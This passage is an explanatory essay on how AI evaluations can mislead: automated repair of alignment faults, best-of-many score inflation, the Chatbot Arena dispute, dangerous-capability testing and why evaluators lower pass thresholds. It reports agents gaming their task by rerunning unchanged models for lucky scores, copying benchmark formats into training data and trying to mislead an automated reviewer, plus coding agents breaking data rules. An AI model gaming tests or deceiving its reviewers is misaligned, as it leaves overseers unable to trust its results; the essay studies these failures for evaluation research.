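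Those are scores on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, and each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. They therefore ran two further checks. First, they tested each fault on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten, the top-scoring method beat the original model. The researchers then used the same benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so the benchmarks were no longer held out for the chosen methods. Second, they used Petri, an automated audit in which another AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the tested model for up to five turns. Petri had played no part in the selection. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length.

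So the repairs fixed at least part of the underlying problem. The breadth of the original tests seems to have mattered, because agents that worked on a single benchmark produced no improvements that carried over to the held-out ones. But beating an untreated model is a low bar, and some of the held-out benchmarks were very similar to the originals. For power seeking, the agents worked on one set of text-adventure games and the check used other games from the same collection. The repairs also lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. The capability check didn't flag these losses because it could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

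A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, a form of selective rerunning that one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its fault. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

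Another experiment is closer to what a large developer does. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of repairing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for results on Petri, whereas the main study used Petri only as a final check, so the 65% is weaker evidence that the repair worked than the audit results for the small models.

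The version of the study on Anthropic's website has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is safer wording because the agents could work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure.

Held-out tests also run out, because when a repaired model fails one, the developer will want to find and fix the cause, and the test then becomes part of the repair process. For this reason, Nostalgebraist suggested consulting some evaluations much less often than others, ideally only once. Developers can also replace tests. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test. In one version, 10% of the traits in the starting pool were deceptive, meaning that they scored well but did harm. After repeated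 selection on a fixed test, about 32% of the surviving models' traits were deceptive. Deception fell significantly only when the test changed over time and the evaluator also became better at telling good traits from bad. The traits were invented, so the percentages mean little outside this toy simulation, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect any test that a developer reuses from one generation of models to the next.

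### The case for training on the measure

According to the Alignment Forum post, using a misalignment detector for training is "doomed", but using one only for the final check is a good idea. The opposing argument is that training on a test changes both the likelihood ratio and the starting odds, and their product determines the odds that a model that passes is safe. Training usually lowers the likelihood ratio, because unsafe candidates learn to pass, but it may also raise the starting odds, because some candidates become safe.

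Suppose that in the standard case training on the test cuts the ratio from 9 to 3 but raises the share of safe candidates from 10% to 40%. The odds that a candidate is safe after a pass are then 3 × 40/60, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. If training raises the share only to 20%, the chance is 43%, less than the 50% the developer would have had by keeping the test out of training. The two approaches give the same chance when training raises the share to 25%. The earlier calculation is the extreme case, in which every candidate learns to pass, the ratio falls to 1, and the repair has to raise the share to 50% to match keeping the test out.

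The timing of the training may also matter. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good results on a test, and its tendencies may still be easy to shape. Penalising bad results then could make it behave better, whereas penalising a finished, capable model might only teach it what to hide. This is a reason to use some measures early and keep others for the end. The idea is still a conjecture, and the experiments on insecure code show that training on good behaviour can leave a fault in place even in models that aren't hiding anything.

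Limited budgets add to this pressure. A developer that can afford only one large training run gains little from a perfectly clean test if the likely result is a failure it can't act on. It may reasonably prefer to make the first model as safe as possible, even if it then knows less about how safe that model is.

The two camps disagree less than the word "doomed" implies. The post admits that real validation isn't random sampling, since engineers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and it argues only that this does much less damage than training directly on the test. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* treats both iterating and training against a detector as useful, and more useful when the detector is more robust. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a better score reflects progress or a detector that has stopped working.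 One way to find out would be to train a model against one of several detectors and measure how well the others still catch the remaining misbehaviour. If they all get worse together, holding some of them back offers little protection.

### Testing the process instead of the model

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the code that people write to train and align a model, rather than the finished model. The developer would run the whole training and alignment procedure in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and definition of failure. Because the environments are simulated, the evaluator can wait to see whether the resulting AI does serious harm, which nobody could safely do in reality.

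The guarantee is statistical. If a procedure fails in a fraction *ε* of environments, the probability that it passes in all of *n* independently drawn environments is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 environments is about 5%. An evaluator who sees that result can therefore be fairly confident that the procedure fails in less than 1% of environments of that kind.

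"Retrain until it passes" is itself a procedure, so an evaluator could run the whole loop in environments where the truth eventually becomes known and count how many repairs were cures. This would estimate *c* directly. The study by Chen and colleagues is a modest step in this direction, since it applies a repair loop to ten known faults and then looks for them by other means.

Kalai acknowledges several obstacles. Each environment needs its own training run, so 300 of them would be extremely expensive unless the runs were very small, and a procedure that works on small models may not work on large ones. The guarantee covers only environments drawn from the same distribution, and the real world has to be a plausible draw from it. Kalai said in the talk that there was no paper on the idea yet. Repeated testing also remains a problem. If a procedure fails in simulation and the developer rewrites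 it until it succeeds in the same environments, it is in the same position as a model retrained to pass a test it failed, and only new environments can show whether the rewrite fixed the problem.

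## What does trying many versions do to capability scores?

To show how capable its model is, a developer can test many versions and publish the best score. That score tends to be too high, even if nobody has retrained any of the versions to do better on the test.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Every measurement contains normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two thirds of the measured scores fall between 1,185 and 1,215. Each version's score is right on average, but the highest of the 20 belongs to the version whose score the noise raised most. That score will be too high by an average of 1.87 standard deviations, or 28 points. If the developer publishes it, the published score will be about 1,228 on average, while a fresh test of the same version will give 1,200 on average.

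| Versions tested | Expected excess of the top score, in standard deviations | With 15 points of noise | √(2 ln *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 points | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17 points | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23 points | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 28 points | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 34 points | 2.80 |

The last column is a common approximation of the second, where *N* is the number of versions. It is an upper bound that becomes accurate only when *N* is very large. For 20 versions, it gives 2.45 standard deviations, or 37 points instead of 28.

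The same thing can happen over time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market and assumes that a developer's published score on each benchmark is its highest noisy measurement so far. If this assumption is roughly right, a developer can climb a leaderboard even if its models don't improve. With 15 points of noise, going from 10 tests to 20 raises the expected highest score by about 5 points.

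### Luck and ability

Real versions differ in ability, so the one with the highest score is usually both luckier and better than the average version. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of true ability across versions, σ_n the standard deviation of the noise, and *m* the figure from the second column of the table. If both follow normal distributions, the top score exceeds the average by *m*√(σ_t² + σ_n²), which splits into two parts:

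real gain = *m*σ_t² / √(σ_t² + σ_n²)

inflation = *m*σ_n² / √(σ_t² + σ_n²)

For 20 versions and 15 points of noise, the results are as follows.

| Spread of true ability (σ_t) | Top score above average | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 15 points | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 points | 63 | 50 | 13 |

As the versions become more different, the top score rises further above the average, but a smaller share of that gap is luck. A large jump after testing many versions therefore does not prove that the score is greatly inflated. To separate luck from real capability, someone has to retest the winner on fresh questions.

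### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 28 points corresponds to winning about 54% of votes, and a lead of 100 points to about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only one variant's score. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 matchups and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers never saw these variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had plenty of opportunity to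 select, but not how much its published score gained.

In a simulation of a developer whose variants averaged 1,200 points, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Some of that gain is real improvement, because the simulated variants differed in true ability. A summary box in the paper gives a much larger effect, about 100 points from 10 variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.

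The researchers also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they acknowledge that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

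LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap when each score has a margin of about 20. But a developer can still gain from chance differences. If those margins are 95% intervals, submitting two identical copies and keeping the better score adds about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

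LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that picking the best of 50 tests inflates a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' own appendix gives a noise level of 6.3 points at 3,000 votes and an inflation of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. The 17.7 comes from the approximation √(2 ln *N*); the exact factor gives about 14, which is not far from LMArena's estimate.

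The larger disagreement is about the rest of the gain. The appendix also considers 50 variants whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and it describes the whole expected gain of about 56 points as a bias that would remain however many votes came in. With the exact factor, the top score would be about 47 points above average, of which 43 would be real and only 4 would be inflation. LMArena argues that any substantial boost must come from a better model, and it has the better case on the arithmetic. It also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

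Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models that outranked a stronger one because its developer could test several variants while the other developer submitted only one. In such a case, the leaderboard may correctly show which released model is better but mislead readers about which developer generally builds better models. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, under a policy published in March 2024, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

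The gain may also be limited to what Arena users like. When the researchers trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, stayed about the same. LMArena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment also involved training rather than choosing among finished versions. Still, the variant that Arena users prefer may not be better at anything else.

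LMArena's first defence was that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that this answer did not address how developers choose which model to release. The rule stops a developer from advertising one model with another's score, but the developer can still release whichever model scored highest.

The operators then proposed a better remedy. They planned to state that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would also label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Suppose 27 equally able variants receive 2,000 votes each. The top-scoring variant's score is about 16 points too high on average. If the leaderboard adds 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones, the expected inflation falls to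 about 8 points, and if it uses only the fresh votes, the expected inflation is zero.

### When selection is nearly harmless

The size of the inflation depends on how precisely the test distinguishes the versions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied a case in which the test could not distinguish them well. They took 75 training runs on mathematics and common-sense tasks, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints. They split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves.

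The selected checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the half of the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. On half of a 500-question test, 1.33 points is only about three questions. Choosing mathematics checkpoints with about 300 separate questions instead of 32 raised accuracy on the final test by 0.32 points, but the researchers still could not show that choosing a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one.

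*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found almost the opposite with coding agents. The agents were asked to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and they could test their changes on 100,000 flights. The researchers then scored each finished program on another million flights that no agent had seen. They used AUC, which is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

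The researchers ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They then calculated what would happen if a user made several attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on the 100,000 flights. The median score on the unseen flights was 0.7412 with one attempt, 0.7493 with three, and 0.7548 with ten. Choosing the best attempt by its score on the unseen flights instead would have given the same medians and changed the average scores by at most 0.00005.

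Selection worked because the test's noise was small compared with the differences between programs. The noise from scoring a program on a million flights was about 0.0005, while programs from one agent and model typically varied by about 0.0107. With 100,000 flights the noise should be roughly three times larger, which is still small. The formula above suggests the winner's score on those flights would be only about 0.0003 too high after ten attempts. That estimate leaves out any inflation from the agents' own tuning, and each agent could run up to 40 experiments on the same flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that they compared two ways of choosing and did not measure how far a winner's score overstates its quality.

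It also mattered that the user was choosing a finished program. If an agent writes a good program by luck, the program stays good when someone runs it again, but the agent's next attempt may be much worse. Scores from a few attempts were therefore a good guide to which program to keep, but they didn't reliably show which agent was better. In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker combination of agent and model scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

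The rule check was also essential, because without it a user who picked the top score would often have picked a program that broke the rules on using data. Ten of the 312 runs broke them, for example by training on the 100,000 flights meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The result held only for flights from the same year; on flights from the following year, the programs kept about a third of their improvement over the original.

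### When a low score is the pass

In a dangerous-capability test, one genuine success shows that the model can do the harmful thing, while one failure shows very little. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, a single attempt misses the capability 70% of the time. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is 0.7^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
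| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had made only three of those attempts, picked at random, there is a 29% chance that all three would have failed, and AISI might then have concluded that the model could not complete the attack.

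Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% interval. Ten failures out of ten would rule out rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, but a much lower rate may be enough for an attacker. Someone who can try 50 times with a 5% chance of success each time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true rate is 5%.

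Selection now lowers the reported score, because a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards may stop testing once it gets a low one. Suppose a model has a 30% success rate, and the developer passes it if it succeeds at most once in ten attempts. The model passes a single set of ten about 15% of the time. If the developer can run up to five sets and report the first that passes, the chance rises to 55%. Pooling all 50 attempts would almost certainly reveal the capability.

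More attempts don't help if the evaluator gives the model poor tools or too little time, because every attempt shares that handicap. The evaluator should try different prompts and tools and then focus on whichever work best, as a determined attacker would. The success rate measured while choosing that set-up will be somewhat too high, for the same reason that the top score among 20 versions is too high. Here the error leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than a missed danger. A fresh set of attempts with the chosen set-up gives an unbiased estimate.

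## Why would an evaluator lower the threshold after a failure?

Rerunning a test, repairing a model and picking the best of many versions all leave the pass threshold unchanged. An evaluator can also produce a pass by lowering the threshold. Even an evaluator that wants only to make the right decision can announce a sensible threshold, intend to keep it, and still have a good reason to lower it when a system falls just short.

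### A threshold the developer doesn't believe

Suppose that approving a safe system is worth 1 to the evaluator, approving an unsafe one costs 4, and rejecting a system for good is worth 0. If the evaluator's confidence that a system is safe is *p*, approval is worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

This is zero at *p* = 0.8, so the evaluator breaks even at 80% confidence.

The developer can work carefully or quickly. Careful work yields a system that the evaluator can be 95% confident in, and approving it is worth 0.75 to the evaluator. Quick work yields 85% confidence and a value of 0.25. Quick work takes less effort, so the developer would choose it if the threshold were 80%. The evaluator therefore announces a threshold of 90%. A developer that believes the announcement works carefully, because otherwise it would have to do the job twice. The evaluator then gets 0.75 without sending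 anything back.

But suppose a quick system arrives anyway. If the evaluator sends it back, it will return at 95% confidence, but the delay will reduce the evaluator's payoff by 0.6, to 0.15. Approving it now is worth 0.25, so the evaluator approves it. The developer foresees this and works quickly from the start, so the evaluator gets the same 0.25 it would have got by announcing an 80% threshold.

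The evaluator still applies a standard, though it differs from the announced one. If delay lowers the payoff by *D*, sending a system back is worth 0.75 − *D*. The evaluator approves when 5*p* − 4 exceeds that value and *p* is above 80%.

| Cost of delay | Lowest confidence the evaluator will accept |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 83% |
| 0.75 or more | 80% |

If the loss from delay is less than the 0.5 that careful work adds (0.75 − 0.25), the evaluator prefers to send the quick system back, and the developer has a reason to work carefully. Setting the announced threshold at the break-even point of 80% also removes the temptation to break the rule, but it removes the incentive for careful work too. The extra ten points are meant to influence the developer's work, which is already finished when the evaluator decides.

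This example has only one release. An evaluator that holds firm gives up 0.10 now but gains 0.50 on the next system if that system's developer works carefully as a result. Holding firm is worthwhile if it raises the chance of careful work next time by more than 20 percentage points. An evaluator with many future releases has much less reason to lower the threshold, unless it treats each release as a special case.

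### How a failure changes the temptation

A failure also lowers confidence in the candidate, which is a reason not to lower the threshold. Suppose the evaluator is 95% confident that a system is safe before a final test that 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass. If the system fails, that confidence should fall to about 68%. Approving it would then be worth −0.61, which is worse than rejecting it, however harmful the delay.

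An evaluator may still be tempted to lower the threshold when the failure is weak evidence that the system is unsafe. With a delay cost of 0.6, the evaluator will approve any system with more than an 83% chance of being safe. A failure lowers that chance from 95% to below 83% only if an unsafe system is at least about four times as likely to fail as a safe one. Near misses and failures on noisy tests may well be weaker evidence than that, so lowering the threshold is probably most common when a system scores just below it.

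A failure lowers the evaluator's confidence in the system, but it can also lower the confidence required for approval by making another round of work look less worthwhile. If the evaluator concludes that another round would reach only 90% confidence, that round is worth 0.5 minus 0.6 for the delay. Sending the system back is then worse than rejecting it outright, so the evaluator will approve at any confidence above 80%.

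The cost of delay may also rise. An evaluator facing a delay cost of 0.3 would send the quick system back, but would approve a similar one a month later if a rival's launch had raised the cost to 0.6. The money and time already spent don't affect either decision.

Failures are also less informative when the developer isn't trying hard. *A Tenure-Clock Problem* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) models an employer who must decide how long to keep a worker on a project. Only a good worker can succeed, and effort makes success more likely. Without a binding deadline, a good worker may put off the hard work. Suppose the employer is initially 50% confident that the worker is good. A good worker succeeds in half of all rounds with high effort and a tenth with low effort. One failure lowers the employer's confidence to 33% if she expects high effort, but only to 47% if she expects low effort. She is then more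 reluctant to end the project, which gives the worker even less reason to hurry.

Evaluators don't always become more lenient. Chen and Ishida show that an employer without a deadline may even stop too early, because learning can be too slow to be worthwhile. Their model has no false passes, however, since a mediocre worker never succeeds.

### Time inconsistency

A rule is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best rule to announce in advance but no longer the best to follow when the time comes. The standard source is Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper on economic policy, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them, so they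 build, and the government pays for the flood defences.

The mathematics is short if each side makes one decision. Let *x* be the quality of the developer's work, *t* the threshold the evaluator will really apply, and *S*(*x*, *t*) the value of the outcome. An evaluator that chooses *t* after the work is finished treats *x* as fixed and looks for the point where

∂*S*/∂*t* = 0

An evaluator that can bind itself in advance knows that *x* depends on *t*, so it looks for the point where

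∂*S*/∂*t* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) = 0

The added term is the effect of the expected threshold on the work. The two conditions agree only if that term is zero, which happens when the threshold doesn't influence the work or when the quality of the work doesn't matter.

Even a far-sighted evaluator may lower the threshold after a failure. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step and still ends up with a worse result than if it had committed to a policy in advance. In their main example, a government tries to reduce unemployment with surprise inflation. People come to expect the inflation, so prices rise faster and unemployment is no lower. Similarly, the evaluator lowers the threshold to avoid a delay, but there would have been no delay if the developer had believed the threshold would hold.

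The flood plain example fits AI testing less well because people can simply choose not to build there, while a developer can work carefully and still produce a model that fails. Rejecting that model does little to encourage care, so the evaluator may be right to lower the threshold.

The other difference is who bears the harm. The policymaker in the paper wants what society wants, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. A developer that evaluates its own model may bear only part of the damage from an unsafe release. If it bears half, its loss from an unsafe approval falls from 4 to 2, and its break-even point from 80% to 67%. This conflict of interest would lower the threshold even if nobody's work depended on the announcement.

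### The soft budget constraint

State enterprises in socialist economies could ignore losses because they expected the state to cover them. The economist János Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. *Soft budget constraint theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) treats it as a commitment problem. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains how it can arise even when the lender only wants to make a profit.

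In their model, a good project needs one unit of money and a poor one needs two, and the bank can't tell them apart at the start. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.5. No bank would knowingly spend 2 on it. But once it has spent the first unit, spending one more brings in 1.5, so the bank continues and loses 0.5 instead of 1. Entrepreneurs with poor projects benefit only if the project is finished. They can predict that the bank will continue, so they apply for the loan.

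Dewatripont and Maskin also sketch a version in which a project's length depends on the entrepreneur's effort. In that version, a believable threat to stop funding makes the entrepreneur finish early, even without a reward. This closely resembles the choice between careful and quick work.

In the credit model, the soft response is to grant more time, whereas for the evaluator that is the strict response and lowering the threshold is the soft one. AI developers may benefit from both. A developer that expects unlimited resubmissions has less reason to get the first candidate right, even if the threshold never moves. A bank that keeps funding a poor project also knows that it is poor and bears the loss itself, while people who rely on a model's pass may not know that the threshold was lowered.

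The remedy may not carry over either. Dewatripont and Maskin find that splitting credit among several lenders can make the threat to stop funding believable. If the first bank has to bring in a second, it must share the proceeds, so it has less reason to monitor the project closely. This makes the finished project worth less. If its value falls below the one unit of funding still needed, nobody will pay to finish it, so entrepreneurs with poor projects don't apply.

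Using several evaluators may not help in the way that using several lenders does, because a second lender has to put in money, while a second evaluator only has to approve the model. Suppose each of three evaluators independently has a 30% chance of lowering the threshold for a weak candidate. The candidate gets through about 3% of the time if the developer needs all three approvals, and about 66% of the time if it needs only one.

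### Four ways to lower a threshold

An evaluator can change more than the threshold number. In the earlier refusal test, a model must refuse at least 98 of 100 hazardous requests. A candidate that refuses 95% in the long run passes about 12% of the time. Each change in the table below makes its release much more likely.

| What changes | Example | Candidate's chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| The number | The evaluator requires 95 refusals instead of 98 | 62% |
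| The reading of the words | Partial help now counts as a refusal, and three in five of the candidate's lapses are partial help | 68% |
| The test | Milder requests replace the hardest ones, and the candidate refuses 99% of the new set | 92% |
| The consequence | A model that fails can go out with extra monitoring | 100% |

Lowering the threshold changes the published number, but loosening the definition of "refusal" does not. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules partly because people can see when a policymaker departs from them. A threshold of 98 out of 100 is a simple rule, but what counts as a refusal is less simple. When the early GPT-6.2 variant helped with a harmless substitute sequence, an evaluator could have counted that answer either way. Such cases are much easier to decide fairly before the evaluator knows whether the decision will change the result.

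In a dangerous-capability test, raising the score that triggers safeguards is equivalent to lowering the threshold. Making fewer attempts to draw out the capability has a similar effect.

### Telling a lowered threshold from an honest correction

Some tests are flawed, and an evaluator that discovers a flaw should fix it. In the model's terms, an honest correction changes the estimate of *p*, the confidence that the system is safe, while lowering the threshold changes how much confidence is enough. An evaluator proposing a new pass mark should therefore be able to explain what confidence the old mark represented and why the new one represents the same confidence, without appealing to the downsides of delay.

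If a change corrects a real fault in the test, someone who doesn't know the candidate's score should be able to see that fault. An error in the answer key can be checked this way, but the claim that a test is too strict is harder to judge without knowing who failed it. The correction should also apply to candidates that passed. If removing ten faulty questions lets the latest model pass, the evaluator should rescore earlier models without those questions and look just as hard for faults that helped models pass.

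If the person who decides on the change has no stake in the launch and doesn't know which way the change will move the result, they have little opportunity to favour the candidate. Even then, the candidate should take a fresh test under the corrected rule, because the evaluator started looking for faults in the rule because of a failure. Publishing the old and new results side by side lets outsiders check the change.

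Sometimes the evaluator's values change for a good reason. For example, a model that can repair dangerous software flaws may be worth more during a wave of attacks, which could justify a lower threshold. The evaluator should then describe the lower threshold as a change of policy instead of saying the test was flawed.

Checking only the failures is a warning sign even when every check is honest. Suppose an exam deserves 63 points, the pass mark is 65, and honest grading varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The exam passes about 25% of the time if it is graded once. If graders regrade every exam that scores from 60 up to the pass mark, and the second score replaces the first, it passes about 40% of the time. If they instead regrade every exam that scores between 60 and 70, it passes about 22% of the time.

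### Do assessors relax their standards?

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, provide the best field evidence. Teachers graded the exams at their own schools, and students needed at least 55 or 65 points, depending on the diploma. The rules required mathematics and science exams that scored 60 to 64 to be graded again. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues looked for unnatural jumps in the number of scores at the cutoffs. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all tests. Students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history and five times as likely in English, according to Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school.

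In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop regrading exams that had just missed passing, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared. The ban on regrading may not explain all of the first drop, since the researchers' early findings had already led to a newspaper investigation and teachers may have known that people were watching.

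Dee and colleagues found that school ratings and teacher pay could not explain the pattern, and argue that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics well.

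This fits the prediction that assessors mostly lower the threshold when a candidate falls just below it, when holding firm seems to have serious downsides and the shortfall seems small. But it doesn't show what happens as failures accumulate, and the evidence on that is thin. None of the studies here follow an assessor who announces a threshold and then sees the same candidate fail repeatedly.

The closest evidence comes from studies of assessors who judge different people in sequence. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to decide each case the opposite way from the last, regardless of its merits. The tendency was stronger after long streaks, so a run of rejections would make an approval more likely. A run of approvals would also make a rejection more likely, which the cost of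 delay doesn't explain.

Research on medical examiners is mixed. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) describe earlier experiments in which doctors judged borderline trainees more kindly after watching weak ones, a difference of 31 percentage points in pass or fail decisions. They then looked for the same effect in a real exam with 113 students, where examiners scored identical videos at different points in the day, and found that weak performances beforehand made no detectable difference. Examiners were slightly stricter later on, giving an average of 18.6 points compared with 19.9 earlier, on a scale from 6 to 27. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports that essay graders can even mark good work down after reading weak work.

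People's willingness to keep trying also depends on how failure feels at the time. Cohen and Erev (2021), in *Over and Under Commitment to a Course of Action*, had participants draw balls from an urn that might contain valuable red ones. The best policy was to stop after seven white balls. When every white ball lost them a point, participants stopped too early in 61% of rounds. When a white ball usually earned a point but had a 1% chance of losing them 199, they stopped too late in 67% of rounds, although the average loss per white ball was the same. In a later version with rare losses, where the best stopping point was six, participants who decided as they went stopped at 10.8 on average, while those who set a limit in advance chose 8.0 on average.

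The experiments were about persistence, and the participants weren't judging anyone else's work. Still, approving models that narrowly miss a threshold may have a similar pattern of outcomes, usually a useful product and rarely a disaster. An evaluator that learns from its own recent approvals could easily conclude that the threshold was too strict.

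## If an evaluator can commit, should the threshold stay fixed?

An evaluator that can commit could promise a fixed threshold, which would keep it from announcing 90% and then accepting 85%. It could instead commit to a published rule that changes the threshold as results come in. Which is better depends mainly on how the developer would respond.

### Paying for tests to persuade someone else

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how a single decision-maker should collect evidence when each piece costs money. The best policy is to approve when confidence rises to an upper limit, reject when it falls to a lower one, and keep testing in between. Both limits stay fixed, because money already spent can't be recovered and the current level of confidence sums up everything learned so far.

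*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits this decision-maker into two players, a developer and an evaluator. The developer pays for the tests and wants approval whether or not the candidate is good. The evaluator gains from approving a good candidate and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives, and the candidate never changes. The developer can give up at any time, which has the same effect as a rejection. The benchmark is Wald's solution, in which a single planner counts both players' gains and losses.

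Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, where the evaluator breaks even at 80% confidence, and both players start out 50% confident that the candidate is safe. A batch of testing typically multiplies the odds of safety by 2.7 if the candidate is safe and divides them by 2.7 if it isn't. Each batch reduces the developer's payoff by a quarter of what approval is worth, and the delay reduces the evaluator's payoff by 0.1.

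If the evaluator approves at confidence *S* and the developer gives up at *s*, then

P(approval) = (0.5 − *s*) / (*S* − *s*)

This holds because testing can't change confidence on average, so the final levels must average to the starting 50%. The developer chooses *s* by weighing its chance of approval against the cost of further tests. A higher threshold makes the developer give up sooner.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, the developer can ask for approval only once and the evaluator must say yes or no, so the developer stops testing as soon as the evaluator breaks even. In the second, the evaluator can always ask for more evidence but can't commit to a threshold. In the third, the evaluator commits to a fixed threshold at the start.

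| Arrangement | Approval threshold | Developer gives up at | Chance of approval | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 80% | 20% | 50% | −0.08 |
| Committed threshold | 94% | 33% | 28% | 0.11 |
| No commitment | 97% | 42% | 15% | 0.07 |

The committed threshold is lower than the uncommitted one. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this holds generally in their main model, where delay matters because both players discount later payoffs. An evaluator that doesn't pay for the tests always wants a little more evidence than it has. The developer foresees this and gives up early on candidates that might have recovered. If the evaluator lowers its threshold slightly from the uncommitted level, it loses almost nothing on the candidates it approves, because that level was already its best choice for a given *s*. It clearly gains from the developer testing for longer, and both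 players end up better off than without commitment.

In the earlier example, by contrast, the evaluator wanted to commit to a stricter threshold than it would later apply, because a strict threshold encouraged the developer to build the system carefully. Here the candidate already exists and the developer is deciding how long to test it, so a strict threshold discourages testing. When a candidate reaches 94%, the evaluator would like to break its promise by asking for more, rather than by accepting less.

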